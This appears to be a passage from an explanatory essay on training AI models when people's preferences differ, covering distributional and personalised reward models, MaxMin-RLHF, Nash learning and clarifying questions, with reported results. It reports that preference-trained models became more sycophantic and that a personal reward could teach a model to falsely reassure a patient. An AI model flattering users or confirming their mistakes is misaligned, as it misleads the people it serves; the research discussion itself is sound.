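A developer could test how much a rubric depends on its writer by asking several people to write criteria and weights independently for the same prompts, then scoring one set of answers under each rubric. If the rankings differ, the developer can give all the writers the same criteria and let them choose only the weights. Any remaining differences must come from the weights. Repeating the exercise after telling the writers who the reader is would show how much of the disagreement came from imagining different readers.

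The developer should check the verdicts on each criterion separately. If two people disagree about whether an answer says how to stop the breaker tripping, one of them has probably misread the answer, or the criterion needs clearer wording. "Explains the danger clearly" is harder to judge, because what is clear to an electrician may not be clear to a householder. It helps to name the intended reader, and the developer could test the explanation on similar people. If the writers agree on every verdict and still rank A and B differently, more careful reading won't resolve the disagreement. The developer then has to choose one set of weights for the criteria, or train a model that can give different readers different answers.

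## Can training allow for more than one good answer?

One score can't serve the patient, the budget officer and the reviewer equally well. A developer can respond in four ways, which differ in the information they require and in what they produce.

| Approach | What it needs | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a spread of scores | Votes that show disagreement, ideally several per pair | A warning that an answer divides people |
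| Fit the score to a person or group | Several choices by each person | Different answers for different readers |
| Change the voting rule | Scores for each group, or predicted votes on any pair | One policy for everyone, chosen by another rule |
| Ask, or offer alternatives | A user who is willing to reply | An answer that fits what the user says |

### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed "distributional" reward models, which predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, and the chance that an annotator prefers A to B becomes

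P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. The other version divides the scale into fixed steps and predicts a probability for each step.

A single pair of answers isn't enough to determine the spread. A 60–40 vote fits a gap of 0.25 with a combined spread of 1 and equally fits a gap of 2.5 with a combined spread of 10. The model has to learn the spread from how similar answers do against many others. Among the ten possible summaries of the drug trial, R gets exactly a third of the votes against seven of the other nine. A summary that everyone found mediocre would beat the bad ones and lose to the good ones, so a wide spread explains R's results better.

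The method detected a conflict that nobody had labelled. When trained only on helpfulness comparisons from Anthropic's data, the mean-and-spread model attributed 89% of the variation in scores to differences between the answers. When trained on helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons together, it attributed 53% to the answers and the rest to disagreement.

Siththaranjan and colleagues then scored each answer by the low end of its range, the value it should exceed 99% of the time. With this cautious scoring, the harmful answer to the jailbreak prompts scored higher 20% of the time under the mean-and-spread version and 13% under the version that used steps, compared with 25% under the ordinary combined model. Accuracy on helpfulness fell by about two points. The improvement came from the cautious scoring, because the distributional models did worse than the ordinary one when they used average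 scores instead.

That caution makes sense where an answer that some people strongly reject may be dangerous, but less so for summaries. R is worth 3, 3 and 9 points to its three readers. That is a wider spread than P or O has, so a cautious score would penalise R the most, even though R harms nobody.

Zhang and colleagues improved the method by using more of what annotators record. Their model treats a gap of less than 0.5 between two answers' scores as a tie, a gap of 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. Training then matches the predicted share of each label to the actual share. If the gap averages zero with a spread of 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of annotators will call a tie and almost none will have a significant preference. If the spread is 3, it predicts that 13% will call a tie and 31% will significantly prefer each answer. Unlike a single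 score, the model can therefore distinguish general indifference from two opposed camps.

They compared it with single-score models on the earlier test of telling strongly divided pairs from the rest. They measured AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a model rates a divided pair as more divisive than an undivided one. On MultiPref, AUROC rose from 0.458 for their best single-score model to 0.615. On HelpSteer2, it rose from 0.489 to 0.648 with a model that predicted how many annotators would give each score from 1 to 5. Both gains are about 0.16, but guessing scores 0.5, and the new models beat that by only 0.12 and 0.15.

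An AUROC of 0.615 is modest in practice. If the ratings of divided and undivided pairs follow bell curves of equal width, a developer catching half of the 74 strongly divided pairs in the MultiPref test would also flag about 145 of the other 426. About one in five flagged pairs would be strongly divided, compared with one in seven of all 500 pairs.

Collecting several votes per pair is also expensive. A budget of 40,000 votes covers one vote on each of 40,000 pairs or four votes on each of 10,000. Zhang and colleagues argue that using a model to predict disagreement is cheaper than collecting several votes on every pair. A developer could collect several votes on a sample of pairs, train the model on them, and then pay for extra votes only on pairs where the model predicts disagreement.

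Someone should also check the facts in a flagged pair before treating it as a matter of taste, since a wide spread may only mean that some annotators missed a mistake. Even when annotators do differ in taste, the spread doesn't show who wants which answer.

### Fitting the score to the reader

A developer who knows which annotator made each choice can also try to learn each annotator's tastes. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) infer these from a few of the person's choices. An encoder reads several pairs that one person has judged and turns them into a probability distribution over a short list of numbers, z. The reward model takes z as an extra input, so the Bradley–Terry formula uses r(x, y, z) in place of r(x, y). Training adjusts the encoder and reward model together to predict the person's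 other choices, and a penalty keeps the distribution of z close to a standard one unless moving it improves the predictions enough. The method doesn't require anyone to name the tastes or record an annotator's age or job.

If the only possible readers were the patient, the budget officer and the reviewer, two questions would be enough to tell them apart. Only the officer would choose O over P, and only the reviewer would choose R over P. Each could then have their favourite summary, for a total of 28 points instead of the 21 they get when everyone reads O. But if each reader gives their true preference only 80% of the time, both replies will be right only 64% of the time.

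Poddar and colleagues had no large dataset of real people with different tastes, so they simulated two users. One always chose the more helpful answer and the other the more honest one, and the researchers left out pairs on which the two agreed. A standard reward model predicted 47% of the choices correctly, and theirs predicted 76%. With four simulated users and a smaller model, the standard model predicted 53% and theirs 61%. So the method can find consistent types of user when they exist, but real people may not fall into such types.

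In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) looked for personal differences in real choices by giving each person a scoring rule with one part shared by everyone and one personal part. They tested this on several datasets, including 200 people from Community Alignment with a median of 225 comparisons each. There, the shared part predicted about 67% of choices that the model had not seen, three percentage points more than the existing reward model they started from. Adding the personal parts changed the accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. Even people with more than 250 comparisons showed no gain, and for 60 new people, a personal part learned from five comparisons made the predictions 1.2 points worse. The personal parts also had no reliable benefit on the chatbot dataset PRISM.

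Eldagla and colleagues also found that the impressive results of an earlier method, LoRe, came from a bug. Its code stored the chosen answer as plain text and the rejected one as a list, so the rejected answer reached the model wrapped in brackets and quotation marks, and the model could identify the chosen answer by punctuation. When they gave both answers the same format, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%.

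Their own method does work when people's tastes differ strongly. On artificial data with opposed tastes, a person's own scoring rule predicted their choices 40 points better than someone else's did. But the researchers built those tastes from the same numerical representation of answers that the method uses, so this test can't rule out tastes that the representation misses. The method also gives each person a single rule for all topics, even though a reviewer who wants statistics about a drug trial may want only one line about a tripping circuit breaker.

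The results may also be poor because annotators rarely see answers different enough to reveal what they want. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) examined sets of four answers that 21 models gave to everyday requests. On average, only 15% of the sets contained an answer that reflected traditional values, although many of the people they surveyed in five countries preferred such answers. When the researchers asked a model to write four answers at once, with diverse values, the share rose to 60%. Similarly, if a model writes four versions of P, the reviewer can't show that she wants R. But this can't fully explain the results of Eldagla and colleagues, because Zhang, Milli and colleagues later used the more varied sets to collect the Community Alignment dataset.

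A shortage of data is a more likely problem in PRISM, which has about 19.5 comparisons per person, according to *EXACT* (2026). Someone who picks the longer answer in 12 of 20 comparisons may like detail, but a person choosing at random would have a 25% chance of picking it at least 12 times. Judging for a particular person is still difficult even for more capable general models. The best frontier model in *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test of personalised judgements, stayed below 76% accuracy in every domain.

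Predicting people's choices is useful only if it leads to answers they like. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 of PRISM's participants back two years later to talk to four models without knowing which was which. The first was an unmodified Llama model, and the second had learned from everyone's PRISM choices together. The third had also learned a set of numbers for each participant, and the fourth had only a description of the participant in its prompt.

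| Model | Chosen after the first reply | Rating compared with the unmodified model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on choices, with personal numbers | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on everybody's choices | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Unmodified | 22.0% | 0 |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Three quarters of the personalised model's gain came without any personalisation. The two trained models differed by about 1.5 points out of 100, which was statistically significant but small. The description may have done badly mainly because it led to shorter replies. These were small models with little data on each person, so a developer with years of someone's conversations might do better.

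Training on people's choices also made the models flatter them more. A language model grader scored the two trained models half a point higher for sycophancy on a ten-point scale, and participants gave more sycophantic conversations higher ratings even after adjustment for length. The analysis grouped the pooled and personalised models together, so it doesn't show whether personalisation makes flattery worse. It could, because when a reward is fitted to one person, other people's choices can't offset that person's taste for flattery.

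A personal reward can also reinforce a person's mistakes. Suppose a patient keeps choosing summaries that wrongly say a drug has no side effects, because he finds them reassuring. In pooled data, other annotators would outvote him, but a model trained on his personal reward would learn to reassure him. As with rubrics, a developer can reduce this risk by ruling out answers with serious errors before using the personal reward to rank the rest.

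### Changing the voting rule

If the policy must treat everyone alike, the developer can still replace the rule that combines people's preferences. MaxMin-RLHF, which Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, learns a separate reward for each group of annotators and trains the policy to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst. Leaving out the KL penalty, the objective is

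max over π of [ min over groups g of the average of r_g(x, y) ]

Suppose each of the three readers stands for a group. The worst-served group gets 5 points from P, 4 from O and 3 from R, so P is the best single choice by that measure. A policy that writes P 10% of the time, O 49% and R 41% does better, giving every reader an average of about 6.1 points. But about two times in five, the patient would get R, which is worth only 3 points to her. The summary with hospital stays and participants gives the readers 6, 6 and 8 points, which is nearly as good for the worst-off and involves no randomness.

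This calculation assumes that different readers' points are comparable. Halving all of the reviewer's points would not change any of her choices, but P would then be worth only 2.5 to her and the rule would pick R as the best single summary. Choices between pairs can't show which scale is right. Poddar and colleagues found that the scores they learned for different users had very different scales, so they replaced each score with the predicted share of rivals that the answer would beat for that user. That puts everyone on a scale from 0 to 1, but like the Borda count it ignores how strongly people feel. On that scale, MaxMin-RLHF would again pick P.

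The rule also gives a group the same protection whether it contains 1% of users or 50%. This helps a minority with a real need, such as the students who depend on the Pell Grant. But if the group is distinguished by a false belief, the rule protects that belief.

Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, needs neither groups nor points. A preference model looks at two answers together and predicts the share of people who would choose the first. Training then looks for a policy π whose answers win at least half the votes, on average, against those of any rival policy π′:

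P(π preferred to π′) ≥ 1/2 for every π′

The method can represent circular preferences because it doesn't give each answer its own score. When only P, O and R are available, the policy always writes P, which beats each of the others 2–1. When all ten summaries are available, majorities prefer P to O, O to the summary with hospital stays and participants, and that summary to P. The policy then writes each of these three a third of the time and never writes R.

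Nash learning produces variety when no answer beats all the others, but one answer can beat the others even when readers need different things. If 60% of people prefer a list and 40% prefer prose, the policy writes only lists unless a KL penalty prevents this.

### Could training reward every acceptable answer?

Chua and colleagues object that a method can model diverse preferences and still converge on one answer per prompt. They want training to preserve all the valid answers. One of their examples is the year of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963 with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Either year can be right, depending on what the questioner means by "Malaysia", but 1975 would be wrong under either meaning.

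They describe their work as a diagnosis and offer no replacement algorithm. Still, a developer could train on their principle by giving every acceptable answer a reward of 1 and every other answer 0. The formula for the best policy implies that training then multiplies the probability of every acceptable answer by the same factor. If the starting model writes P 60% of the time, O 30% and R 10%, and all three are acceptable, those shares stay the same. At β = 0.05, an unacceptable answer becomes nearly 500 million times less probable relative to them. Small differences in popularity no longer determine what the policy writes, but it keeps the starting model's tendencies and still has no information about which summary a particular reader needs.

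The harder problem is deciding which answers should get the 1. Chua and colleagues counted an answer as supported if at least two of three people accepted it. If readers accept only summaries worth at least 5 points to them, R fails this test, because only the reviewer accepts it. Requiring just one acceptance would let R pass, but so would any answer with an invented fact that one annotator missed. Chua and colleagues define a valid answer as one that is acceptable from some legitimate point of view, rather than by a count of votes, but they don't observe this directly and give no procedure for deciding which points of view are legitimate. "Hidden Consensus" therefore gives a criterion for judging training methods, but that criterion can't become a training objective until someone decides which answers are acceptable.

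### Asking the reader

When a prompt doesn't show who the reader is, a policy can ask, "Is this for a patient, a budget or a scientific review?" If the three kinds of reader are equally common, giving each their favourite summary scores 9.3 points on average, compared with 7.0 for always writing O. Asking is therefore worthwhile unless the reader's lost time and irritation amount to more than 2.3 points. But if 90% of readers are patients and the rest are split equally, always writing P averages 9.5 and asking averages 9.9, so asking is worthwhile only if the lost time and irritation amount to less than 0.4 points.

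The policy could also offer two summaries, O and R. If each reader used the one that was better for them, the readers would get 8, 9 and 9 points, or 26 of the possible 28, though everyone would have more to read.

People seem fairly comfortable stating what they want. Participants in *PRISM-X* gave an average acceptability rating of 74 out of 100 to methods that rely on explicit judgements or stated preferences, and 52.5 to methods that infer preferences from things like demographics or chat history.

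Training may still discourage clarifying questions, because developers often use language models as judges. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested scored these questions lower than answers covering several interpretations. Among the most divisive WildBench prompts, there were six cases where the request was unclear and one of the models asked the user what they meant. The benchmark's judge preferred another model's answer in five of them.

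Six cases are very few, and the study didn't test whether users would have preferred the question. Sometimes a direct answer is better. But the result is easy to understand, because a judge shown only the first reply sees the drawback of asking a question but not the benefit.

The same judges also favour one side when people disagree about refusals. On MultiPref pairs where annotators were divided and one answer complied while the other refused, the judge preferred the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When both answers refused, those that suggested a solution usually won, and those that plainly stated an inability to help usually lost. A policy trained on these verdicts would learn to answer the way the judge prefers, even though annotators disagreed about which answer was better.

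A developer could test questions more fairly by scoring the whole conversation, including the answer that follows the user's reply, and subtracting something for the extra turn. Someone has to give that reply. Simulated users would be cheap, but in *PRISM-X*, GPT-4o was a poor substitute for the individual participants it simulated. It identified a participant's favourite of four models 40% of the time when it read that person's actual conversations with them, and 32% of the time when it held its own. Guessing would give 25%, while the model that participants rated highest was also the one they ranked first 69% of the time. The simulations recovered the overall order of the models fairly well, so they may help to decide how often a policy should ask questions, but they are weak evidence of what one user would say.

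### The case for one default

For many requests, a single consistent default is a reasonable choice. The budget officer and the reviewer can discuss the drug trial more easily if they have read the same summary. A default requires no personal data, and a developer can test it thoroughly before release, which is much harder when answers vary with each user's history. *PRISM-X* also suggests that a model trained on everyone's choices can provide most of the current benefit of personalisation.

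Consistency matters more where a wrong guess about the user could do harm. A developer may reasonably decide that a model should refuse certain requests if even a few annotators think it should. Zhang and colleagues recognise such policies as legitimate and criticise benchmarks for penalising them.

An informed reader can easily get a different summary from the default. The reviewer can write "for a scientific review" and get R, if the model can still write it after training. But if the default is O, the patient may not know that the trial found side effects, and so has no reason to ask about them. A line listing the topics the summary leaves out would tell her what she could ask for.
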